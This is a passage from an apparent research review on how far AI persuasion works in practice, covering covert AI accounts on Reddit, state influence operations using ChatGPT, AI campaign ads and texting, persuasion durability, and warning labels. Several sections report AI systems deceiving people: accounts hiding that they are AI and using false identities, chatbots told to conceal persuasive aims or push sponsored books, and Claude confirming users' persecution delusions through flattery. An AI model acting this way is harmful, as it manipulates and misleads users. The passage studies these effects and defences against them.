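Together the studies suggest that a slanted tool can influence people who use it to work out what they think about an issue, but has little effect on those who mostly use it for other things. Mor Naaman, senior author on the autocomplete study, worries that large numbers of people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Autocomplete is already widespread, and Williams-Ceci mentions Gmail, Google Docs and social media in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. But most emails are not about political issues such as the death penalty. The effect on a population depends on how often people write about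 politics with suggestions switched on, which an experiment that assigns the topic cannot measure.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView to test AI on users who had not agreed to take part in a study. Users of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure success. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*, reported that the AI comments changed minds more often than comments by people.

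Reddit users and others condemned the experiment because people had debated AI accounts they believed were human, without knowing about the experiment or consenting to it. Several of the accounts had also used false identities. The researchers abandoned the project after the backlash, and Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used the archive to examine how the accounts presented their identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

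The experiment had an advantage over paid studies because readers engaged with the AI only when they found its comments worth answering. But its measure of success was crude. A delta shows that someone said they had changed their mind, not how far they moved or whether the change lasted, and some users may award one out of courtesy. The comparison with people is also loose, because human commenters choose which posts to answer and may write only a line or two. Inventing a relevant life story also gives an account an advantage over honest commenters that has little to do with the quality of its arguments. Other researchers can use the released archive to study the accounts' tactics, but it contains only AI comments, so they cannot use it alone to tell how well people would have done on the same posts.

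The result is even weaker evidence about reach, because users of r/ChangeMyView go there to hear opposing views. The AI accounts therefore had a willing audience, which most propagandists lack. In that respect the experiment resembles Kalla's open conversation more than the hidden one, even though the accounts concealed that they were AI.

### Foreign influence operations

Researchers recruit participants for their experiments, but governments that run covert propaganda have to find their own audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

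The Russian operators ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, most of its output seems to have been genuine research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate leaked documents, but mostly to write reports for their superiors.

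KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that the furthest-reaching part of the campaign began in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. The story then appeared in the Polish news, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

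CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-category scale of impact, higher than any other it had disrupted. The rating reflects public comments by politicians in several countries, not a measured change in anyone's opinion. The operators' own accounts of their success are unreliable, because they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

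The Iranian operation wrote under the names of seven invented journalists, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to help edit the articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, in about a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the social media activity in category 2, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*.

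Those two ratings differ even though the same operators had the same AI tools for both. The articles appeared on sites that already had readers, while the comments had to attract their own. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 influence operations it has studied since early 2024. Not every article had to get past an editor, since one of the outlets was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior staff review. But the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles.

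AI helped the Iranian campaign more than the Russian one. Fake institutions and forged letters long predate chatbots, and the Russian operators could have tricked a school without one. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that AI let the Iranians produce prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which an operation like theirs would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Neither campaign resembled the largely autonomous swarm in the first threat model.

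OpenAI can report only on operators who use its products. A more careful group could run a downloadable model on its own computers and leave no trace at OpenAI. The operations in these reports may therefore be clumsier than average, and Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught.

### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns could pay to put AI-generated adverts in front of voters. At least $187 million was spent promoting such adverts for the midterm elections of November 2026, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, and that many of those candidates lost.

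At the five cents a view that Chen and colleagues used for YouTube adverts, $187 million would buy more than 3.7 billion views. If the adverts had little effect, it was probably not because voters never saw them. Holding voters' attention is harder than showing them an advert. A programmer in Texas told NHPR that he remembered thinking an AI advert was "so clearly fake", but he could not recall anything else about it. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks many of the adverts failed because they were absurd. One showed a Senate candidate and his allies as Greek soldiers hiding inside a Trojan horse.

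The results of individual races are weak evidence either way. Ken Paxton's supporters used AI in an advert to show his Republican rival in Texas, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won that primary, then lost the general election to James Talarico after his side made several deepfake adverts of Talarico. Nobody knows how Paxton would have done in either race without the adverts, so the results don't show whether they helped him.

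The adverts also test something different from the chatbot experiments. Although a video generator produced the pictures, the adverts were still ordinary one-way messages. Viewers could not raise an objection and get a reply, and the ability to respond in this way gave chatbots their advantage over single messages.

Some campaigns did have AI agents hold text conversations with voters. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted.

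The few people who stay for an hour, far longer than most experimental conversations last, may be unusually open to persuasion or already enthusiastic supporters. Even if Vector's 35,000 conversations had matched the 21% success rate of Kalla's open ones, the firm would have persuaded about 7,350 people across all its clients. That could decide a close local race if enough of them lived in one district, but not a national election.

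Foreign campaigns did no better at attracting voters, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University said that an operation must first reach people, and that most small ones are likely to fail at this. Another academic, Chong Ja Ian, cautioned that some interference may not have come to light, partly because its targets have reasons to keep quiet.

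Disclosure rules covered only part of this activity. About 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, and not all of them required a label. In most states, a campaign did not have to tell voters that they were texting with an AI. If people penalise AI outreach, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, campaigns have a reason not to disclose it where the law allows.

### How many people ask AI about politics

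Far more people go to AI for political information than reply to a campaign's texts, but estimates of how many people use AI this way depend on how the survey question is worded.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| US adults who had used chatbots for election information in the 2026 cycle (Pew Research Center) | 8% |
| US adults who had used AI for election-related information (National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center) | 40% |
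| US adults who used chatbots to look for information of any kind (Pew, February 2026) | 42% |
| Americans who at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results | 65% |

Even the lowest figure represents more than 20 million adults, about 600 times the number of conversations that Vector reported. CITP Blog compares the two election surveys and notes that they may leave out people who saw an AI summary in an ordinary search engine. These people did not choose to consult AI and may not remember seeing the summary.

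In October 2026, a Yale study observed about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races who used a chatbot at least once a week. Most asked the chatbot for basic facts such as the candidates' names, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). Taking part in a study about the election may have prompted some of these requests, and weekly users are not typical voters, so the figure does not apply to the whole electorate.

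The chatbots recommended a candidate more often when these users had explained their own views. ChatGPT did so in 79% of such conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased.

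A separate audit, reported on CITP Blog, found almost no such advice. In the last four days of the campaign, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts. ChatGPT gave outright recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results probably differ because CITP's participants asked fixed questions, while the Yale participants could explain their priorities and follow up. Audits that use a standard list of questions could therefore miss the conversations in which an assistant influences a voter most directly.

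The CITP Blog study also tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changed its answers. Participants asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Turning memory on moved answers about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly by changing what the answers emphasised.

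This kind of slant pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of its effect would cancel out across an electorate. It fits the commercial drift model better than the tilted assistant model. It could still make voters less likely to hear a good argument from the other side, although the difference in a single answer is small, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

Campaigns have noticed that voters consult chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a system from the liberal-leaning group Run for Something that tracks what chatbots tell people about a candidate. CampSight showed that chatbots did not recognise one Denver-area transport board as an elected office. A candidate for the board then got profiles of himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that it would list the race. Consultants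 now also advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit so that chatbots will pick up information about them. In this case voters got better information, but a front group could plant a false claim in a source that chatbots rely on in the same way, without having to attract voters itself.

### Is attention the real obstacle?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI as well as bad ones. For example, a health agency with an excellent chatbot for helping people stop smoking would still have to get smokers to open it.

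Tadepalli makes a similar case from the absence of visible effects. If the experimental results carried over to real life, campaigns and intelligence agencies with access to the same models should be having obvious success, and Tadepalli sees none. Participants in experiments volunteer their time, may not hold their opinions strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default, conditions Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". The argument covers only direct communication, not an AI that controlled a platform's recommendations.

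The low reply rate to campaign texts directly supports Tadepalli's claim that attention is scarce, but the argument from opinion polls is much weaker. Tadepalli reasons that if AI adverts had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but instead Democrats did, by about four points in key races. Polls can miss by several points for many reasons, and an error of that size would hide a one-point gain from advertising. The polls would also have included part of any effect, because voters who saw the adverts early would have told pollsters their new opinion.

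Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations is out of date. It comes from OpenAI's first report in 2024, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point scale. By October 2026 OpenAI had recorded a 4 and a 5. Both of these campaigns succeeded by reaching the existing audiences of real newspapers and politicians. They therefore do not refute the argument about attention, but they show that an operation can get attention without AI that is good at attracting people.

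Those who remain worried reply that the most plausible effects, such as a shift of one percentage point among an assistant's users, are too diffuse to notice. But anyone who believes the effects can't be seen in election results, polls and platform data can't also treat them as established, and has to look for them in large randomised experiments. Kalla's experiment is the best so far, and it estimated an effect close to zero.

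Growing use is another reason for caution about the 2026 results. Pew's figures come from two different questions and do not measure growth, but they suggest room for it, because five times as many adults look things up with chatbots as have asked them about the election. The technology will also improve. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that by 2028 AI adverts would be as good as any in history, and predicted that campaigns would aim them at individuals based on their online behaviour. The UK experiments give some reason to doubt that such targeting would help much, since personalisation added at most one point to a chatbot's effect.

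The most serious reply to Simon's and Tadepalli's argument is that the owners of popular assistants already have people's attention. The argument applies to outsiders who must interrupt people, and has much less force against these companies. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that companies have growing financial incentives to build commercial influence into chatbot conversations, and a company that can covertly promote a product this way could also promote a policy.

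Even an assistant with many users may get few chances to discuss politics with them. A person who uses one for an hour a day on spreadsheets and recipes gives it little reason to mention taxes, and people would notice if it kept raising the subject, as they did when Grok kept bringing up South Africa. Kalla's chatbot waited for an opening, and the shift was tiny. The Yale participants who asked for help choosing a candidate provided the opening themselves. Researchers could repeat Kalla's experiment in the weeks before an election, slanting the chatbot towards one candidate and counting how often each user raised the race. This would show how much influence an assistant has when voters want its advice, but it would be hard to do ethically, because a slant strong enough to detect could change real votes.

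## Whether effects last, change conduct and add up

A voter who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot in September can affect a November election only if the new opinion lasts until polling day and the voter acts on it. Most experiments ask for people's opinions within minutes of the conversation, so they cannot show whether either happens. An opinion that would otherwise fade would also last if daily use of an AI system kept renewing it.

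### What remains after one month and after ten

Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants in their first UK experiment a month later. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The conversations had moved people by about 9 points, so roughly 3 to 4 points were left. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that around half of the effect had lasted in Britain, according to Vanguard, but the paper's figure is more reliable.

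In the United States, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect on people's preference between Harris and Trump remained more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai consider this persistence an answer to critics who expected the initial shifts to be volatile and inconsequential. But the original effect was small, and the third that remained is only about 0.8 points out of 100.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers recontacted participants in the three opinion experiments, and 2,782 rated the same policies again.

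| Study | Time since conversation | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | Over a month | 2–3 points | 0.8 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 1 month | 9 points | 3–4 points |
| Chen and colleagues, US | 5 weeks | 13 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, UK | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |

The last row suggests that the effect doesn't fade at a steady rate. If people lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, as the one-month results would suggest, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to far less than 0.01 points after ten months. It seems more likely that most of the shift disappears within weeks and a small part fades slowly. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, and the true effect in the last row could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

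Even a small effect after so long is evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It also counts against the idea that AI's influence is unusually shallow, because 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, which was too little to distinguish from zero. One reason to expect AI's influence to be shallow is that psychologists have found that people soon lose opinions they adopted without much scrutiny, and a chatbot that writes 300 words in an instant leaves little time for scrutiny.

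How much this fading matters depends on the threat model. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, so most of the effect would remain when people vote. A persuasion race requires AI to keep people committed to an ideology for years, and a conversation that loses six-sevenths of its effect within ten months could not do that unless it were repeated.

### Conspiracy beliefs

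*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found a much more durable change. The researchers asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked with the AI about something else. The treatment reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, they asked participants about their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation.

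In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that Costello and colleagues applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added spliced rows to the study's public data. Their corrected data archive, from September 2026, covers 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still reports the 20% reduction and the two-month result. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The immediate effect therefore looks sound, but within the original study the two-month result depends on the first experiment alone.

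One possible reason these beliefs stay changed while political opinions drift back is that people who learn that a piece of evidence was false have little reason to start believing it again, whereas supporters of Harris or Trump hear from campaigns and friends every day. If so, we can infer little from the result about how long a chatbot could make someone believe a falsehood, because other people would keep supplying the evidence against it.

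A later study tested whether such conversations affect what people believe about new events. Its 1,514 participants held conspiracy beliefs about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that people who had talked with the chatbot about the first attempt had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

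### How follow-up surveys can mislead

Some participants never return for the second survey, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose a chatbot moves 1,000 people by an average of 10 points, and the 800 who return a month later still show an average shift of 5 points. Half of the effect seems to have lasted. But if the other 200 have gone back to their original opinions, the average shift across all 1,000 is only 4 points (0.8 × 5). The average is even lower if those 200 stayed away because the conversation had turned them against the chatbot's side.

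Lin and colleagues lost 16% of their participants. When they assumed that all of them had reverted, the share of the effect that lasted fell from about a third to a quarter. Costello and colleagues lost 14%, and under the same assumption the effect in their original analysis was still 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 straight after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues based their one-month figures only on people who answered both surveys. About a third of the participants missed the ten-month follow-up, but those who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans, so dropout is unlikely to explain AI's lead.

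Asking the same question repeatedly can also inflate estimates of persistence. Someone who remembers answering 60 after the conversation may answer 60 again to be consistent, even if their opinion has slipped back to 52. A control group does not remove this bias, because its members have no shifted answer to repeat. Researchers could measure the bias by not asking some participants the question right after the conversation, only before it and at the follow-up. The problem is probably smaller after ten months, when few people would remember the number they chose.

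The American figure of one-third has a further weakness. Lin and colleagues calculated how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up, because a simple comparison between groups can easily miss a small effect. In their simulations, this method detected persistence in 85% of scenarios and the simple comparison in only 41%. But the method also counts changes in people's answers that had nothing to do with which candidate the chatbot supported. When the researchers simply compared people who had heard the case for Harris with people who had heard the case for Trump, 26% of the original effect remained, which could be due to chance.

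### From opinions to votes

A lasting change in opinion may still not change what a person does. Researchers have measured several steps between opinion and action, but there is less evidence for each step closer to an actual vote.

| Step | What AI conversations changed |
|---|---|
| Opinion of a candidate or policy | From 2–3 points (US presidential candidates) to over 10 (UK policies) |
| Choice of candidate "if the election were today" | Gap between opposing chatbots: 2–3 percentage points in the US, 6–10 in Canada and Poland |
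| Stated likelihood of voting | About 2 points among a candidate's own supporters in the US, with no reliable overall effect in Canada |
| Signing a real petition | More than 10 percentage points |
| Giving away part of a £1 bonus | 21 pence per person |
| Casting a real vote | Not measured in these experiments |

The second and third rows come from Lin and colleagues. Their chatbots changed the preferences of people who opposed the candidate, but mainly existing supporters became more likely to say they would vote. The stated chance of voting had little room to rise, since at least half of the American participants had already put theirs at 100%. According to Vanguard, Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States switched their stated vote, but added that intentions are not the same as votes.

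These intentions are also hard to track over time. At the American follow-up, people who had heard the case for Harris were still about 3 percentage points more likely than people who had heard the case for Trump to say they would vote for her, but the two groups were equally likely to say they would vote for Trump. A real effect should have shown up in both answers, so the follow-up was probably too small to establish whether the effect lasted.

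Real votes are harder to study because ballots are secret. Researchers can use public records to check whether an American voted, but not for whom. They could measure a chatbot's effect on results by inviting voters in randomly chosen precincts to talk with it, then comparing the official counts there with those in other precincts. The experiment would need very many precincts, because most invited voters would never open the chat. It would also raise an ethical problem if the chatbot took sides.

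A chatbot that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing conduct. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that information-heavy conversations, which did best at shifting opinions, have been less effective at getting people to take political action. A developer that tested a model only on opinions could therefore underestimate how well it would gather signatures. In the donation trial, the AI did use facts, but these were about what a donation would achieve.

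The results of an action can also outlast the opinion behind it. About four and a half months after the donation trial, participants had another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these second donations, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, a vote counts even if the voter later regrets it, so a short-lived shift in opinion when people vote could have a permanent result.

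### Do repeated conversations add up?

If a chatbot argues for the same position every month, its effects could add up. They could also level off once the user has heard the best arguments, or the user could notice the pattern and start to resist. A simple calculation shows how much these outcomes would differ.

Suppose a voter starts at 40 out of 100 in support of a higher minimum wage and discusses it once a month with a slanted assistant. Each conversation adds 5 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The first conversation takes the voter to 45. A month later they have slipped to 42, and the second conversation takes them to 47. The third takes them to 47.8. The gains shrink because the voter has more to lose each month, and the shift settles where the monthly loss equals the monthly push:

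settled shift = monthly push ÷ (1 − share kept each month)

Here that is 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3 points. The voter ends up moving between 43 and 48 and never crosses the midpoint, no matter how many years the conversations continue.

The result depends heavily on how fast the shift fades. If it had faded steadily to the 14% that remained after about ten months, people would have kept about 82% of it each month. At that rate, the voter would settle 27.8 points above the starting position (5 ÷ 0.18) and become a supporter. The table adds two invented variations. In the saturation variation, each conversation is 20% weaker than the one before. In the resistance variation, every conversation from the fourth onwards pushes the voter 2 points the other way.

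| Assumption | If 40% is kept each month | If 82% is kept each month |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add | Settles at 48 | Settles at 68 |
| Effects saturate | Peaks at 46 in month 2, then returns to 40 | Peaks at 51 in month 5, then returns to 40 |
| Resistance develops | Peaks at 48 in month 3, then settles at 37 | Peaks at 52 in month 3, then settles at 29 |

The first and third rows would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that stopped after three months. After a year, though, a voter who kept 82% of the shift each month would be a supporter in one case and a firmer opponent than before in the other.

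Frequent conversations can make up for fast fading. If the voter who keeps only 40% of the shift after a month had the same conversation every week instead, about 81% of the shift would survive from one week to the next, and support would settle at about 66. If the effects do add up, how often people consult an assistant could therefore matter more than how long the effect of any one answer lasts.

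Direct evidence on whether effects add up is limited. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people received either one or three persuasive messages about climate change. The messages were two days or a week apart, and the researchers followed participants for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect more durable, but only in the short term. The study did not use a chatbot, and three messages are few compared with daily use. Kalla's eight-week experiment with a slanted chatbot comes closer to daily use, and its tiny final effect suggests that effects accumulated little, if at all, at least on a subject that users may seldom have raised.

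### Flattery and reliance in ordinary use

Many people already bring their problems to an AI assistant every day, while campaigners may struggle to get a monthly conversation with a voter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, used AI models to rate how far each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

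| Pattern | What it concerns | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | Belief | Severe risk in 0.076% of conversations, with signs of actual distortion in 0.048% |
| The user hands over moral judgements | Values | Severe risk in 0.01–0.1%, with no actual distortion detected |
| The user hands over personal decisions | Conduct | Severe risk in 0.01–0.1%, with signs of actual distortion in 0.018% |
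| The user becomes attached to the assistant or cannot function without it | Feelings and habit | Severe cases of each in more than 0.01% |

The figures for actual distortion also include conversations with only moderate risk. They are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

Only the first row directly concerns false belief. Someone who depends on a chatbot to get through the day may still have an accurate view of the world. But the researchers found that conversations with signs of attachment or dependence were more likely to carry a risk of distortion and to show that it had occurred. This is a correlation, and people in distress might be both more dependent and more prone to false beliefs whatever the assistant said.

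Flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' stories became more elaborate over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Most of the groups the researchers identified escalated in a similar way. The effects seem to add up within a single conversation, but without a control group nobody can tell how far the same users would have gone without Claude.

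The study cannot show whether effects accumulate over weeks or months, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a million conversations contain 760 severe cases. These could come from 760 people with one bad conversation each or from 76 people with ten each, and the second group would be in much greater danger of losing touch with reality. Researchers would have to follow the same users, with their consent, to tell which is happening. They would also have to assign some of those users at random to a less flattering assistant to learn whether flattery was the cause.

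The findings also have limited relevance to politics. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether a partner was a narcissist. Across all three kinds of distortion, about 5% of conversations about society and culture carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development.

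Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk appeared to rise, especially after May 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find them would miss many.

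## Whether audiences and institutions can resist

The fifth premise, that resistance is weak, could be wrong because users can argue back, rival campaigns can reply, and regulators can require a chatbot's sponsor to disclose its aim. Researchers have tested users' defences far more than responses by rivals or regulators.

### Gullible or vigilant?

Many thinkers, from the ancient Greeks to some modern social psychologists, have held that people defer too readily and so accept messages that harm them. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues instead that people have well-functioning "epistemic vigilance", meaning that they compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate the arguments. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier attributes this vigilance to evolution, because anyone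 who was easy to manipulate would be in serious trouble. Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, adds that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers fail.

If people are vigilant, AI should persuade them of truths more easily than of falsehoods, warnings about its motives should reduce its influence, and an adviser that keeps being wrong should lose their trust. If they are gullible, accuracy, warnings and track record should all make little difference. The large shifts in belief in AI experiments suggest that people aren't simply stubborn. But the shifts don't show whether people are gullible or vigilant, because a vigilant person should also change their mind when a stranger with no obvious motive supplies dozens of relevant facts.

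Some critics accept that people are vigilant but doubt that this protects them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that writers have exaggerated people's gullibility, but questions whether vigilance makes successful deception rare. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI may evade both the defences that evolved for judging human speakers and, by imitating scientific writing, people's checks on content. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental result.

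Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy.

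On average, people did not filter out the falsehoods. But the researchers had chosen people who were unsure, and someone with no firm beliefs on a subject has little to check a new claim against. Participants did show one sign of discernment, since 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

### Labels and warnings

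Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was always instructed to persuade with facts and not reveal that goal, and only what participants saw around the chat window varied.

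| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. They learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of participants in every group, including the group with no label, knew they had talked to an AI. The longer disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would defend, its method and its instruction to hide the goal. People who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so campaigns have a reason to avoid such disclosure unless the law requires it.

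The experiment can't show which part of the longer disclosure caused its effect. The effect could weaken as people get used to such notices, or it could be larger outside the experiment, where people can close the chat as soon as they read one. The plain label may be more useful on social media, where readers often can't tell that a post came from a machine.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning about chatbots in general can reduce their persuasive effect. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short paragraph before talking with an AI about politics. It explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings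 reduced attitude change by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%).

The general warning cut the shift by a modest 1.8 points in the first experiment, on housing, and 3.2 points in the second, on a range of political questions. The second reduction fell just short of statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

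The 48% figure may understate how much the warning protected people. The chatbot usually argued against a participant's first answer, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle when researchers ask again. Some of the change among people who saw no warning was therefore probably this drift rather than persuasion, and no warning could have removed it.

The two studies are consistent if people already know that they are talking to a machine but don't consider that someone may have told it to argue for one side. People became more careful once they had a reason to doubt the speaker's motives, which supports Mercier's account. But they needed a warning to become more careful, and even then their opinions shifted about half as much as before.

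A warning could also weaken honest persuasion, though one study found little sign of this. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories beforehand that an AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell about as much as that of people who weren't warned. Of the variations the researchers tried, only telling the AI not to use facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. Suspicion may weaken strong evidence on a factual question less than it weakens one side's case on a political issue. If so, warnings would do the most damage to weak arguments. Neither team tested this directly by giving the same warning to people who hear a true case and people who hear a false one.

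### Why some warnings failed

In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, an AI writing assistant suggested slanted ways to finish people's sentences. Warning people did not help, whether the warning came before or after the task. A warning afterward comes too late to change how someone handles the suggestions, but the earlier warning also failed, so timing cannot be the whole reason.

Wording might explain part of the difference, but it is probably not enough of an explanation either. Scientific American describes the advance warning as one about misinformation, and someone on guard against false claims could still accept a slanted suggestion that contains none. But Mor Naaman, the senior author, told the magazine that participants had also heard that the AI would be, or had been, biased, which is close to Orchinik and Rand's warning.

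The task itself is a more likely cause. In a chat, the user can see an opponent making claims and can object to them. Autocomplete inserts suggestions into the user's own sentences with no visible opponent, so even someone who has learned to distrust the assistant may not know what to argue with.

In a shopping experiment that fits this explanation, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one title in five was secretly sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those who used a chatbot told to push those books. When the researchers warned chatbot users and marked the books "Sponsored", 56% still chose one, a drop that chance could explain. Someone looking for a novel usually has no position to defend, and may not mind that a publisher paid for the suggestion if the book looks good.

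If warnings worked by helping people defend a position, they should have protected opponents of a policy more than its supporters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such difference, which counts against this explanation. Researchers could settle the question by giving one group a persuasive chat and another group slanted autocomplete on the same issue, with the same warning for both.

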